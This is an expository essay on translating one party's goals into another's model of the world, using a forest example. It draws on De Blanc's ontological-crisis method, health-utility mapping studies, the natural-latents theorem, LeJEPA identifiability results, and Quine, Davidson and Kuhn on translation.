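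But it also removes the protection that the restriction was supposed to give. The parties' scores now include their beliefs about consequences, and the condition doesn't apply to beliefs included in this way. If "duel" and "no duel" are treated as outcomes, the two gentlemen agree on everything the condition covers. Both are certain that choosing "duel" leads to a duel, and both score a duel at 0.1 and no duel at 0. Their agreement to duel therefore meets the condition, even though Gilboa and his coauthors wanted the condition to disqualify it.

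Parties who share few events therefore get either a condition that covers almost none of what they care about or one that no longer screens out contradictory beliefs. They can still choose a plan by each evaluating the options in its own terms, and this may be all they need for a single decision when both have good forecasts. If they also want to know whether they agree for compatible reasons, or to warn each other when a forecast is wrong, at least one of them has to express what it cares about in terms the other can use.

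## Rewriting one party's goal in the other party's terms

Asking each party to score every plan is easy when there are only three plans, but impractical when one machine has to plan for both parties over many steps. Three possible actions at each of ten steps make 59,049 fixed sequences, and there are far more plans that respond to observations, too many to ask the villagers about. Planning software normally avoids this by scoring states and working out which plans lead to the good ones, but then it needs a score from each party for every state it can represent.

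Critch's combined model provides these scores by keeping both parties' models side by side. This only works if each party has a model the machine can run, and the villagers' model of the wood may exist only in their heads. Sometimes it is also too late to consult a party. For example, health services often need utilities for patients in a finished trial when the only record is a symptom questionnaire.

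In these cases, the planner needs a merged utility function over one party's state space, so someone has to rewrite the other party's goal in terms of those states.

### Translated utility

Suppose U is the villagers' utility function, s stands for one of their states and t for one of the system's. The villagers' *translated utility* for t is

Û(t) = Σₛ P(s | t) U(s),

where P(s | t) is the probability that the villagers' description s is true, given that the system's description t is true. In other words, it is the utility the villagers can expect if all they know about the world is t.

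Decision theorists treat vague descriptions in this way. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, recalls Richard Jeffrey's observation that a proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it can be true, weighted by their probabilities. "The canopy is in the old class" can be true with the grove, which is worth 10 to the villagers, or without it, which is worth 4. If the two are equally likely, the proposition is worth 7 to them.

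As Schwarz notes, these averages change when the agent's beliefs change. The villagers' original function contained no beliefs, because it scored only states that specified everything they cared about. After translation, the statement of what the villagers want includes a belief about how often groves survive.

Neither party's model contains P(s | t), since each model covers only that party's states. The probabilities can come from records that describe the same situations in both vocabularies, or from a comparison of the two models, which is the approach De Blanc tried.

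### De Blanc's method

De Blanc uses what he calls finite state models, which have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the new state produces an observation. Two kinds of table describe the whole model. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a single table A gives the probability of each observation in each state.

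The agent has an old model O₀, on which its utility function is defined, and a new model O₁. De Blanc looks for a map φ that assigns each state of O₁ a probability distribution over the states of O₀. The translated utility of a new state is the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities.

He wants the map to depend only on the structure of the two models and to ignore the names of the states. If the models are identical apart from the names, φ should match each state with its counterpart, and if they are nearly identical, it should nearly do so. To find such a map he also needs a second one, ψ, that goes from old states to new ones. (He writes it φ⁻¹, although it may not be a true inverse.)

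A good pair of maps lets each model simulate the other, which computer scientists call *bisimulation*. The map φ translates a state of the new model into the old model, which predicts the effect of an action, and ψ translates that prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold for every action and with the two models exchanged. De Blanc also wants the models to predict similar observations after translation.

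He measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence D, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another and equals zero when they are the same. The best maps minimise the total

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each of the two observation terms. This appears to be a mistake, because the tables would not fit together with the extra maps included, and his explanation leaves them out.

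### The corridor

In his example, the agent believes it is in a corridor with four squares. It can step left or right, stays where it is if it walks into an end, and sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc used a hill-climbing search, which makes small changes to the maps and keeps those that lower the total. The search reached different solutions from different starting points, so he took the best of ten runs. In that run, each end of the new corridor matched the same end of the old one, the new second square matched the old second, and the new fourth matched the old third. The new middle square was split almost evenly between the old second square (probability 0.503) and the old third (0.496). The translated utility is 1 for the right end and 0 everywhere else,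 which is what most people would expect.

This goal does not involve the uncertain part of the map. If the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, the middle square of the five would be worth about 0.5 and the fourth 1. De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting point. That is true at the ends of the corridor, but the middle square returns as itself only about 28 percent of the time and as each of its neighbors about 36 percent of the time.

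De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to finite state models, and the computation becomes intractable for large ones. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and agents that get new sensors or motors.

In an online discussion of *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* by Peter de Blanc, one commenter thought that so many hard philosophical problems remained that looking for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature". Another asked why he had chosen the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is not symmetric. The asymmetry is less of a problem for the total divergence than for any single term, because each model takes a turn as the standard and swapping the models leaves the total unchanged. The first objection is harder to answer, and the example of one small corridor is not enough to do so.

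### From one agent to two parties

De Blanc's agent trusts its new model more and intends to discard the old one. When there are two parties, each keeps its own model, and each model may contain details that the other lacks.

The method also requires both models to have the same actions and observations. De Blanc can assume this because both models belong to one agent with fixed sensors and motors. Two parties need to agree on a list of shared actions and observations, as in Critch's compatible models. Without that list, swapping left and right throughout the corridor gives an equally good fit, so the search could match the corridor back to front and give the left end to a party who wanted the right.

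Shared observations are a better basis for translating goals than shared words. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) describes an "alignment map" that converts one subject's representation of a state into a form another subject's world model can process, and warns that two subjects can agree on a word while connecting it to different things. The villagers might call a wood old because their grandparents played in it, while the system's "old" class depends on the width of the crowns. Both uses pick out the same woods in this example, but the common word doesn't guarantee that they will, so De Blanc's rule of ignoring names helps here.

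Somebody also has to choose the probabilities. A single agent can use its own, but the villagers and the system may assign different probabilities to anything both can describe, and the system has none for groves. If their models give different probabilities for the same observation, no set of joint probabilities can agree with both, so the translator has to override one of them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises this problem for any agent that reasons with models at several levels of detail, and treats de Blanc's crises as a special case of translating between models that don't match.

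An agent translating its own goal benefits from an accurate translation, but the system's owners benefit if the villagers' goal is translated into one that is easy to satisfy. Two parties therefore need a translator they both accept and a way to check the translation. They also still need to weight the two goals, since translation doesn't make their scales comparable.

### The wood in the system's terms

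If the monitoring system does the planning, the villagers' goal has to be a function of canopy class and cost. Based on past records, the grove has an even chance in either canopy class, so a young canopy is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 6 = 3 to the villagers, and an old one is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 10 = 7. The last column of the table shows what the villagers would actually get.

| Plan | System | Villagers, translated | Sum | Product | Villagers, own terms |
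|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 10 | 3 | 13 | 30 | 0 |
| Keep | 6 | 7 | 13 | 42 | 10 |
| Thin | 7 | 7 | 14 | 49 | 4 |

Both rules now choose "thin", and the villagers get 4 points instead of 10. When their goal is rewritten in the system's terms, the villagers appear not to care whether the wood is kept or thinned, so the system's small preference for thinning determines the choice.

The villagers still lose if their translated scores, which run only from 3 to 7, are stretched to run from 0 to 10 again. "Clear" then scores 0, and "keep" and "thin" both score 10. The sums for "clear", "keep" and "thin" become 10, 16 and 17 and the products 0, 60 and 70, so "thin" wins. No other rescaling would make "keep" win, because any rescaling gives "keep" and "thin" the same score. For the same reason, no positive weights can make the weighted sum choose "keep", however much weight the villagers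 get.

*Interpretation as Linear Transformation* (2025) describes this kind of failure in general terms. It represents concepts and goals as vectors and treats interpretation as a linear map from one agent's space of values to another's, which can distort, amplify or annihilate part of a message. In the example of the wood, translation annihilates the villagers' concern for the grove. That concern now adds the same 3 points to every plan, so it can't affect the choice between them.

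The translated figures are correct as averages over all the woods in the records, including the value of 7 that villagers placed on an old canopy. But thinning this wood destroys the grove, so the choice of plan is evidence about whether the grove survives. The translated utility leaves out that evidence because it depends only on the resulting canopy and cost. To include it, the planner would need the probability that the grove survives given both the system's state and the plan. Someone would then have to forecast each plan's effect on the grove, which translation was supposed to make unnecessary.

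### How much of the goal survives

A translation can only preserve differences in value that show up as differences between the other party's states. A standard result in statistics separates these from the rest:

Var(U) = Var(Û) + E[Var(U | t)].

The variance of the villagers' utility is the variance between the system's states plus the average variance within them. The second term measures *translation loss*, the differences in value that appear in the villagers' own utility but not in their translated utility.

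If the two canopy classes are equally likely, then so are the villagers' four states, with utilities of 0, 6, 4 and 10. These have a mean of 5 and a variance of 13. The translated scores of 3 and 7 have a variance of 4. The remaining 9 comes from differences within each class, where the utility is always 3 points above or below the class average. The translation therefore keeps about 31 percent of the variance. Changing the unit or zero of the villagers' scale doesn't affect this percentage.

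Real translations can lose this much. The best-studied ones come from health economics, where researchers "map" answers to one questionnaire onto another that yields a utility. The second questionnaire is usually the EQ-5D, which asks about mobility, self-care, everyday activities, pain and anxiety, and converts the answers into a number, with 1 for full health and 0 for a state as bad as being dead. Most mappings are regressions that estimate the average utility for people who gave certain answers, so their outputs are translated utilities.

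Fayers and Hays (2014) write in *Should Linking Replace Regression When Mapping from Profile-Based Measures to Preference-Based Measures?* that the variance of scores predicted by a simple linear regression equals the original variance times r², where r is the correlation between the two measures. They cite a review of 33 comparisons in which the median share of variance explained was 49 percent, and a study of the skin disease psoriasis in which it was 24 percent. They suggest requiring a correlation of at least 0.70 even for comparing group averages, a standard that up to half of published studies fail. The correlation in the wood example is about 0.55.

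The surviving share of the variance is a useful warning, but it doesn't show whether the compromise will go wrong. Suppose the villagers gave 8 points to the wood's age and only 2 to the grove. About 94 percent of the variance would survive translation. In the parties' own terms, "keep" would still beat "thin" by 16 to 15. After translation, both plans would be worth 9 to the villagers, and "thin" would win by 16 to 15. The villagers would lose only 2 points this time, and they would lose them because the small part of their goal that disappeared was the part that distinguished the two leading plans.

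One can instead bound the worst-case loss. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) studies agents that plan with a simplified model in which several detailed states are merged into one. If merged states differ by at most ε in their rewards and in where each action leads, the loss from planning with the simplified model is at most a fixed multiple of ε. This bound is useful when ε is tiny, but in the wood, the system's ontology merges states that differ by 6 of the villagers' 10 points. At that distance, the bound is uninformative because it is larger than the greatest possible loss.

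### Strong preferences come out weak

Averaging makes extreme scores less extreme. In their own terms, the villagers prefer "keep" to "clear" by 10 points, which outweighs the system's 4-point preference for "clear". After translation, the villagers prefer "keep" by only 4 points, and the two plans tie. Translation therefore makes a party's preferences look weaker than they are, and a rule that adds both parties' scores will tend to favor the party whose goal was not translated.

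Mapping is also less accurate for very sick patients. Gebert, Hage and colleagues (2025), in *Translating the EORTC CAT core and the QLQ-C30 to the EQ-5D-5L*, used data from 878 women with metastatic breast cancer to map two cancer questionnaires onto the EQ-5D. Their preferred model was almost exact on average. Among patients it hadn't been fitted to, its typical error was about 0.05 for those with utilities above 0.8 and about 0.24 for those below 0.6, whose health it tended to overestimate. The smallest difference that matters to cancer patients is thought to be about 0.06. Few of the patients were that ill, which may account for some of the error. But Rowen, Brazier and Roberts (2009), in *Mapping SF-36 onto the EQ-5D index*, also found that mapping overestimated health in severe states. They doubted that it suited patients in poor health or cases where one measure lacks a dimension that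 the other has.

Fayers and Hays propose replacing regression with *linking*, which stretches the scores until their mean and spread match those of the target measure. This corrects the shrinkage but adds no information. *Mapping the medical outcomes study HIV health survey (MOS-HIV) to the EuroQoL* compared regression with two methods based on patients' ranks. Regression made the standard deviation 26.6 percent too small, compared with 0.3 and 1.7 percent for the rank methods. Regression still had the smallest squared error, though one of the rank methods had the smallest absolute error. In the wood example, linking would give the villagers a score of 1.4 for a young canopy and 8.6 for an old one. This would break the tie between "keep" and "clear", but "thin" would still win.

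### Who translates, and in which direction

Translating the system's goal into the villagers' terms instead would have served the villagers much better. Suppose that, in the records, young woods are worth 10 to the system on average and old woods 6.5, with or without the grove. The system's translated scores are then 10 for "clear" and 6.5 for both "keep" and "thin". For "clear", "keep" and "thin" respectively, the sums are 10, 16.5 and 10.5, and the products are 0, 65 and 26, so both rules choose "keep". This translation loses only the system's one-point preference for "thin" over "keep".

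However, a planner that uses the villagers' states must be able to predict what happens to the grove. If only the system's model runs on a computer, the translation will go into the system's terms even though that loses more. The parties also can't undo a translation made by regression by reversing it. Fayers and Hays point out that regressing one measure on another and doing the reverse produce two different lines. With a correlation of 0.70, a score 10 points above average is only 4.9 points above average after being translated there and back. Linking avoids this by using a single line for both directions.

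Asking the party itself may work better than relying on statistics. *Estimating an exchange rate between the EQ-5D-3L and ASCOT* converts between a health measure and a social care measure. The two differ so much in concept that a strong statistical relationship was unlikely, so the conversion uses people's preferences over the states that each measure describes. Similarly, the villagers could look at the system's canopy classes and costs and rate how much they would like each combination. They would then at least do the averaging themselves, and the goal is theirs. But they would still have to give "old canopy" a single score at any given cost, without knowing whether the grove was there.

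The choice of target vocabulary can matter as much as the method. Gebert and colleagues converted the same answers to a cancer questionnaire into utilities in two ways. Mapping them onto the EQ-5D gave an average of 0.815, while a scoring system designed for cancer gave 0.642. The first figure is close to the EQ-5D average the patients reported, so the gap probably reflects a difference between the two measures more than an error in the mapping. A health service would still reach different conclusions about a treatment's value depending on which measure it used.

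### Which records

The definition of translated utility doesn't specify where the probabilities should come from. Abel and colleagues score a merged state by a weighted average of the detailed states inside it, and they allow any weights that add up to one. Depending on the weights, an old canopy's value to the villagers could be anywhere from 4 to 10, and a young one's anywhere from 0 to 6. The equal-weight sum could then be highest for "thin" or "clear", but never for "keep" unless the cost also carried some information about the grove.

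*Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces via State Abstraction* (2022) weights each detailed state by how often a particular policy visits it, so the translation depends on how people behaved when the records were made. Suppose the records come from a time when foresters left most old woods alone, so nine in ten old woods still had their groves, and no young wood had one. An old canopy would be worth 9.4 to the villagers and a young one 0. By the translated scores, thinning the wood would look nearly ideal for them, although it would really give them 4. The paper avoids this problem by considering only cases in which all the states merged together have the same rewards, so the weights don't affect the reward.

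Fayers and Hays recommend checking whether a mapping stays the same when researchers estimate it from different groups, such as patients of different ages or with different diseases. The village could compare mappings estimated from different valleys' records. If an old canopy is worth 9 in one valley and 5 in another, the regional average is a poor guide to either.

Some records would give the right answer for the wrong reason. Suppose they covered only woods that had been cleared, kept or thinned under these same three plans. "Keep" and "thin" have the same canopy class but different scores in the system, so they must differ in cost. The cost would then be enough to tell which plan had been used, and so whether the grove survived. The translated scores would be 0, 10 and 4, the same as the villagers' own, and both rules would choose "keep". But the villagers' love of the grove would be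 recorded as a liking for a certain cost. If prices changed so that thinning cost what keeping used to cost, the planner would give thinning the full 10 points.

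## Checking whether a concept is sure to have a translation

Before the villagers hand over their goal for translation, they want to know whether the system's ontology is sure to contain what they care about. If the system is a large neural network, they can't find out by reading its model, so a test they could apply to their own concept would help.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that agents who make the same predictions can test whether a concept is sure to have a translation. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about some part of the world but may explain it with different latent variables. Alice wants to be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's turns out to be. If it is, anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable can work out the value of hers, and a goal that depends on hers can be rewritten in his terms with no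 translation loss.

### The conditions

The theorem concerns two observables, X₁ and X₂. They might be two places, or one place at two times. It uses three conditions:

- *Agreement on observables*: Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂.
- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent variable. To someone who already knows the variable, X₁ carries no further information about X₂.
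- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone determines the latent variable, and so does X₂ alone.

The bias of a die mediates between two sets of rolls, since the rolls have nothing else in common. The color of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, because any patch shows the color. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium has both properties, at least approximately, because any sizable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and distant chunks are independent once the temperature is known. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a *natural latent*.

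Their central result is that a mediator determines anything redundant. In the exact case, Alice can read her concept off either X₁ or X₂ alone, and the two readings always agree. Given any value of Bob's mediating variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two readings are independent too. If her concept still had probability p of one value and 1 − p of another, two independent readings would disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is zero only if p is 0 or 1. Bob's variable must therefore determine the value of Alice's concept.

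Every other mediator contains at least the information in a natural latent, so a natural latent is the smallest possible mediator. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents over the same observables, each agent's latent is a function of the other's.

### A case with three coin flips

Let T, N₁ and N₂ be independent fair coin flips. The first observable is the pair (T, N₁) and the second is (T, N₂), where N₁ and N₂ are noise. T is a natural latent because each observable determines T, and the two observables are independent given T.

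Bob may use any latent variable that mediates. The table lists four candidates and how many bits of uncertainty each would leave, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip.

| Bob's latent variable | Does it mediate? | Unknown about T | Unknown about N₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Yes | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| T and N₁ | Yes | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| T and N₂ | Yes | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| A constant | No | 1 bit | 1 bit |

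Every mediator determines T, so Alice can be sure that a goal about T has a translation, but not that a goal about N₁ does. Suppose she gets 10 points if N₁ is heads and nothing if it is tails. If Bob's model contains only T, her translated utility is 5 in every state, so she appears not to care what happens.

The table also shows why redundancy is necessary for a guarantee. An observable always mediates between itself and the other one, so Bob might use X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable. A concept that is a function of every mediator must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone, which is what redundancy means. Wentworth and Lorell also assume that Alice's own variable mediates. Without that assumption, a constant would pass the test, because any variable determines a constant. The assumption hardly matters for a compromise, because the villagers need the system to be able to compute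 their concept, whether or not it explains everything the observables have in common.

If a concept isn't guaranteed to have a translation, some possible Bob lacks it, but the actual Bob may still have it. In the second row of the table, Bob's model contains N₁ and Alice's goal translates perfectly. She would have to examine his model to find that out.

Even a guaranteed translation may be hard to find. For example, Bob's model could contain a private coin flip K and a second variable that equals T when K is heads and the opposite of T when K is tails. Neither variable alone carries any information about T, but together they determine it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

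### Two batches of coin flips

Exact redundancy is rare, so the theorem also has an approximate form. It measures error by entropy, the average number of bits still unknown. If Alice can determine her concept from either observable to within ε bits, and Bob's variable mediates to within δ bits, then his variable determines her concept to within δ + 2ε bits.

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes the median result, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. (If heads is 1 and tails is 0, the median is the side that came up more often.) At the start she considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. The coin's bias mediates exactly, since the two batches are independent given the bias. The median is nearly redundant, because both batches will have the same median unless the bias is very close to one half. Someone who has seen only the second batch has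 an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. By the theorem, someone who knows only the bias has at most about 0.12 bits. The actual uncertainty is roughly 0.04 bits, so the bound is about three times the true figure but still useful.

For a yes-or-no concept, 0.12 bits of uncertainty means that the best guess is wrong at most 6 percent of the time. If each wrong guess lost 6 points, the average loss would be at most 0.36 points per guess. But entropy doesn't measure how much each mistake matters. The same 0.12 bits could include a rare mistake that a party would consider a disaster, so a small error in bits doesn't guarantee a small loss in utility.

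Splitting the evidence into many observables makes the bound worse. Wentworth and Lorell note that for 1,000 rolls of a die, it is better to treat the first 500 and the last 500 as two observables than to treat each roll as a separate observable.

### The grove

Suppose the grove stands in the eastern half of the villagers' wood. The canopy over either half shows whether the wood is old, so the wood's age is redundant. Any system that explains why the two halves match must have some variable that encodes age, whatever its designers call it. The villagers' first 4 points are therefore sure to have a translation.

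Only the eastern half shows whether the grove is standing. Like N₁, the grove fails the test by a full bit, because past records give it an even chance of survival whatever the canopy looks like. A system can explain everything the two halves have in common and still treat the grove as noise. The test shows that the villagers shouldn't have assumed the monitoring system would have a concept of the grove. The theorem doesn't establish that the system lacks one; that follows from the example's description of its ontology.

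This application generously assumes that the sensors detect the grove's trees and that the system predicts those readings as well as the villagers do. If the grove doesn't affect the readings, it isn't among the shared observables and the theorem doesn't cover it. The same is true of many things people value, such as the sincerity of a promise, which sensors may never detect.

A second record would change the result. If the villagers had two photographs of the grove from different days, and the system had to explain why the photographs match, then every model that did so would have to encode the grove. A party worried about one of its concepts could ask for such records to be included in the other party's training data.

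### How much depends on agreement

Redundancy and mediation both depend on how the parties divide the observables. In the case with three coin flips, the observations contain T twice. If Alice and Bob put both copies of T in one observable and both noise bits in the other, the two observables share no information, and T is no longer guaranteed a translation. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can agree on some division. Villagers and a machine may easily agree on a division by place or time, but the choice determines which concepts are guaranteed a translation, so each party has a reason to argue for a division that suits its own goals.

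The requirement that both agents make the same predictions is more serious, because agents with different concepts have usually learned from different data. A reader of *Why Care About Natural Latents?* raised the case of an AI that learns from variables humans can't learn much from. The reply was that the theorem still applies to whatever part of the world both agents predict alike. That is correct, but the theorem then doesn't cover the parts that the AI predicts better than humans do, where its unfamiliar concepts are most likely to be useful.

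Nearly equal predictions don't guarantee a translation either, as the forum post *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* acknowledges. In an invented example, Alice expects two sensor logs of ten million random bits each to be unrelated. Bob agrees, except that he sees a one-in-a-million chance that the second log is a copy of the first. Their probabilities for any event differ by at most one in a million. Alice needs no latent variable, but Bob needs one that holds the content of the log whenever there is a copy. His variable comes very close to being a natural latent under his own predictions, yet on average it carries about 10 bits that Alice's model doesn't have.

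In the discussion of the post, a commenter questioned whether agents trained on somewhat different data would differ in this way. The discussion also raised doubt about whether concepts should survive small changes in belief, since a short report of one decisive experiment can rightly change the categories a scientist uses. The counterexample depends on an extreme event. In all but one case in a million, Bob's variable is empty and the translation is perfect. That is probably good enough for everyday goals. It is much less reassuring if one party wants to prevent a rare catastrophe, because the concept it needs may be one that nearly equal predictions don't determine.

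*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* develops a version of natural latents for minds that look for the shortest description of their raw data. This version requires a shared set of data instead of equal probabilities, and the villagers and the system may not have such a set.

### Concepts that observers can only estimate

Nobody can determine the exact bias of a coin from a finite number of flips. For variables like this there is a weaker, *stochastic* form of redundancy, which requires only that someone who has seen one observable learns nothing more about the variable from the other. The guarantee of translation depends on the stricter, *deterministic* form, so it matters whether a good deterministic natural latent exists whenever a good stochastic one does.

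Wentworth and Lorell once believed they had proved that a stochastic natural latent guarantees a deterministic one. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* describes how Alfred and Jeremy spent about 20 hours working through the proof, hoping to improve it, and then found a fatal flaw. In their numerical searches, which covered only small variables, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the error of the best stochastic one. They had hoped to prove a general bound using three simple latents that exist for any pair of observables: a constant, a copy of the first observable and a copy of the second. A reader pointed out a case where this approach fails. If two strings share their first k bits and are otherwise independent, each of these simple latents has an error of k bits, while a latent consisting of the shared bits has no error.

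Lorell's 2026 post *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* announces a new Lean-verified proof that, for any two finite observables, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Lorell relied heavily on language models and had not studied the proof's internals closely, but another researcher, who had independently formalized the same conjecture, confirmed that the proof also works for that version. Commenters reduced the factor to 96.

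If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, the original bound allows the deterministic latent an error of 1.771 bits, enough to lose a yes-or-no concept completely. With a factor of 96, the allowed error is 0.096 bits. But the theorem shows only that some deterministic latent exists, and a party's utility may depend on a different one.

### A guarantee for one class of learned representations

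*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) gets a translation for every hidden variable by making strong assumptions about the world and about how one party learns.

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, is a neural network that learns to give similar internal representations to related observations, such as two frames of the same video. A version called LeJEPA also pushes the representations toward a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which stops the network from giving every observation the same representation. Klindt and colleagues assume that the world consists of independent Gaussian variables z, which drift at random with a correlation of ρ between consecutive observations, and that an unknown process turns these variables into images or other data. They prove that any representation that fully meets both training objectives must equal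 Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

The reason is that nonlinear distortions correlate less well over time. Any feature of the representation can be split into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts, with shares w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on of its variance. Between successive observations, the feature's correlation is

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

Since ρ is less than 1, the sum reaches its maximum, ρ, only when the whole feature is linear. Training for similarity therefore favors linear features.

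If two machines learned about the same world in this way, one would represent it as Q₁z and the other as Q₂z, and a single rotation would convert either into the other. This is a direct inference from the theorem. The rotation would give the machines a complete translation in both directions, whereas natural latents cover only what two observables have in common.

However, Klindt and colleagues also prove that, within the class of worlds they consider, the result holds only if the hidden variables are Gaussian. The wood's age and the grove's survival are yes-or-no variables, so the result doesn't apply to them.

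In simulations that met the assumptions, a linear map recovered more than 99.9 percent of the variance of up to 1,024 hidden variables. The researchers then trained a network on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. The recovered share was 95 percent when they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian process with high correlation over time, but never more than about half overall when a controller moved the arm toward goals. Both cases used the same kind of arm and images, so the failure came from how the arm moved. The records of a managed wood would also come from people pursuing goals.

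Even perfect recovery leaves the rotation unknown, so the representation may contain the grove only as a mixture spread across many learned variables. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to move a cup while keeping a knife still. If one learned variable mixes the two positions, changing it moves both objects.

Their remedy relies on different hidden variables usually affecting different parts of the data. Suppose one variable affects two pixels and another affects a third pixel, which makes three dependencies. If a rotation mixes the variables, each mixture affects all three pixels, which makes six dependencies. Zheng and colleagues therefore search for the rotation with the fewest dependencies. They prove that this isolates every hidden variable, up to sign and order, as long as no two variables affect exactly the same data and no dependencies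 happen to cancel out.

The remaining ambiguity about sign and order matters for goals. The villagers would still have to find out which variable represents the grove and which direction means it is standing. If they got the direction wrong, the planner would work to destroy the grove. De Blanc's search had a similar problem, since without labeled observations it could match the corridor back to front. Even in the most favorable mathematical case, the two parties need some shared reference points, though a few examples that both can identify would be enough to fix the sign.

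### Quine and the choice between translations

Wentworth and Lorell present their theorem as a response to a problem associated with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, citing his 1975 paper on theories that make the same predictions but differ in content. Quine's better-known argument about translation is in *Word and Object* (1960). In it, a linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The linguist could translate the word as "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Each translation would fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, provided the linguist translated other words to match. Quine concluded that no further fact makes one of these translations correct.

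The theorem about natural latents doesn't refute this. Whenever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, so each description determines the other, and the theorem treats them as the same variable. The theorem limits how much two models with equal predictions can differ in the information they carry.

For a compromise, Quine's indeterminacy is mostly harmless as long as each party evaluates the plans itself, because its choices between plans are part of the behavior that every acceptable translation has to fit. The indeterminacy becomes dangerous when a planner applies a translated goal to plans that the party has never considered. By "the grove", the villagers might mean certain trees or a certain piece of wooded ground. If nobody has ever felled and replanted a grove, the records fit both meanings, but a plan to do so would destroy the grove in the first sense and keep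 it in the second. Real translators face more ambiguity than Quine described, because he considered translations that fit all possible behavior and they have only the behavior on record, although they can resolve some of the ambiguity by asking.

### Davidson, Kuhn and partial failure

Donald Davidson, in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), argued that the idea of a wholly untranslatable way of describing the world makes no sense. If nobody could translate any of a creature's sounds, there would be no good reason to think that they were a language. He argued that we can't get around this by supposing that the creature's statements are true in its own terms, because we have no understanding of truth in a language that is independent of translation. He also doubted that anyone could clearly identify a partial failure of translation. To interpret other people, we have to assume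 that they agree with us about most things, and where they seem to disagree, the evidence doesn't sharply separate a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs.

If Davidson is right, parties who can interpret each other as having goals already share a great deal that a compromise can build on. It isn't clear that this applies to the monitoring system, because its owners know it has a utility function from having written it, without interpreting anything it said. Assuming agreement is also risky in a negotiation. A translator who looks for as much agreement as possible may decide that the villagers' talk of the grove is just a request for an old canopy.

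In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel objected to Davidson's argument. Some people will never be able to understand general relativity, but they would be wrong to conclude that there is nothing to understand. Similarly, other beings might have concepts that no human could acquire. Translation between people and such beings would be one-sided. The system might be able to represent everything the villagers want, but the villagers could not check what the system's goals are or whether it had represented theirs correctly.

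Thomas Kuhn's *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983) argues that most terms keep their meaning when a scientific theory changes, but that small groups of terms that people learn together may have no equivalent in the new theory. This claim is narrower than the total untranslatability often attributed to him because *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) called rival theories incommensurable. His main example was phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning materials released. The philosopher Philip Kitcher had argued that a modern reader can translate texts about phlogiston case by case, taking the chemist Joseph Priestley's "dephlogisticated air" to refer sometimes to oxygen and sometimes to nothing. Kuhn accepted that readers can work out such references. He denied that the result is a translation, because it replaces one term with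 several unrelated ones and so loses the connections that made Priestley's reasoning coherent.

The wood seems best described as a case of this kind of local failure. Its age translates but the grove doesn't, just as T translates but N₁ may not. A local failure can still be a large one, since the villagers care more about the grove than about the wood's age. One can also respond to such a failure without translating. Kuhn pointed out that historians can learn the language of phlogiston and use it correctly even though they can't render it in modern terms. Similarly, teaching the system to recognize the grove would give its planner a new variable to score.

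## Measuring how well human concepts match machine features

Before anyone teaches the system to recognize the grove, the villagers can check whether it already does. The theorem about natural latents identifies concepts that every model with the same predictions must contain, but a particular trained model may contain others, which people can look for by examining its internals. Suppose the system gets its canopy classes from a neural network that processes aerial photographs. None of the classes is for the grove, but the network turns each photograph into thousands of internal numbers, called *activations*, which may differ between woods with a grove and woods without one.

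Researchers can test activations for one named concept, split them into features without naming anything in advance, or compare them with another network's activations.

### Probing for a named concept

A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of activations that a researcher fits to labeled examples. To build one for the grove, the villagers would label several hundred photographs "grove" or "no grove". They would then look for weights w and a constant b that make w·a + b positive when the activations a come from a photograph labeled "grove", and negative otherwise. The probe's score is the fraction of photographs left out of the fitting for which the sign is correct.

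A high score shows that a simple formula can use the activations to tell the two groups apart, but the formula may be detecting something other than the grove. Suppose that, as in one of the earlier sets of records, nine in ten old woods had groves and no young wood did. If half the woods are old, a probe that detects only the canopy is right about every young wood and nine tenths of the old ones, or 95 percent overall. It would also report a grove in a wood that had just lost one to thinning. The villagers could discover the mistake by testing the probe on old woods alone, where it would do no better than always answering "grove".

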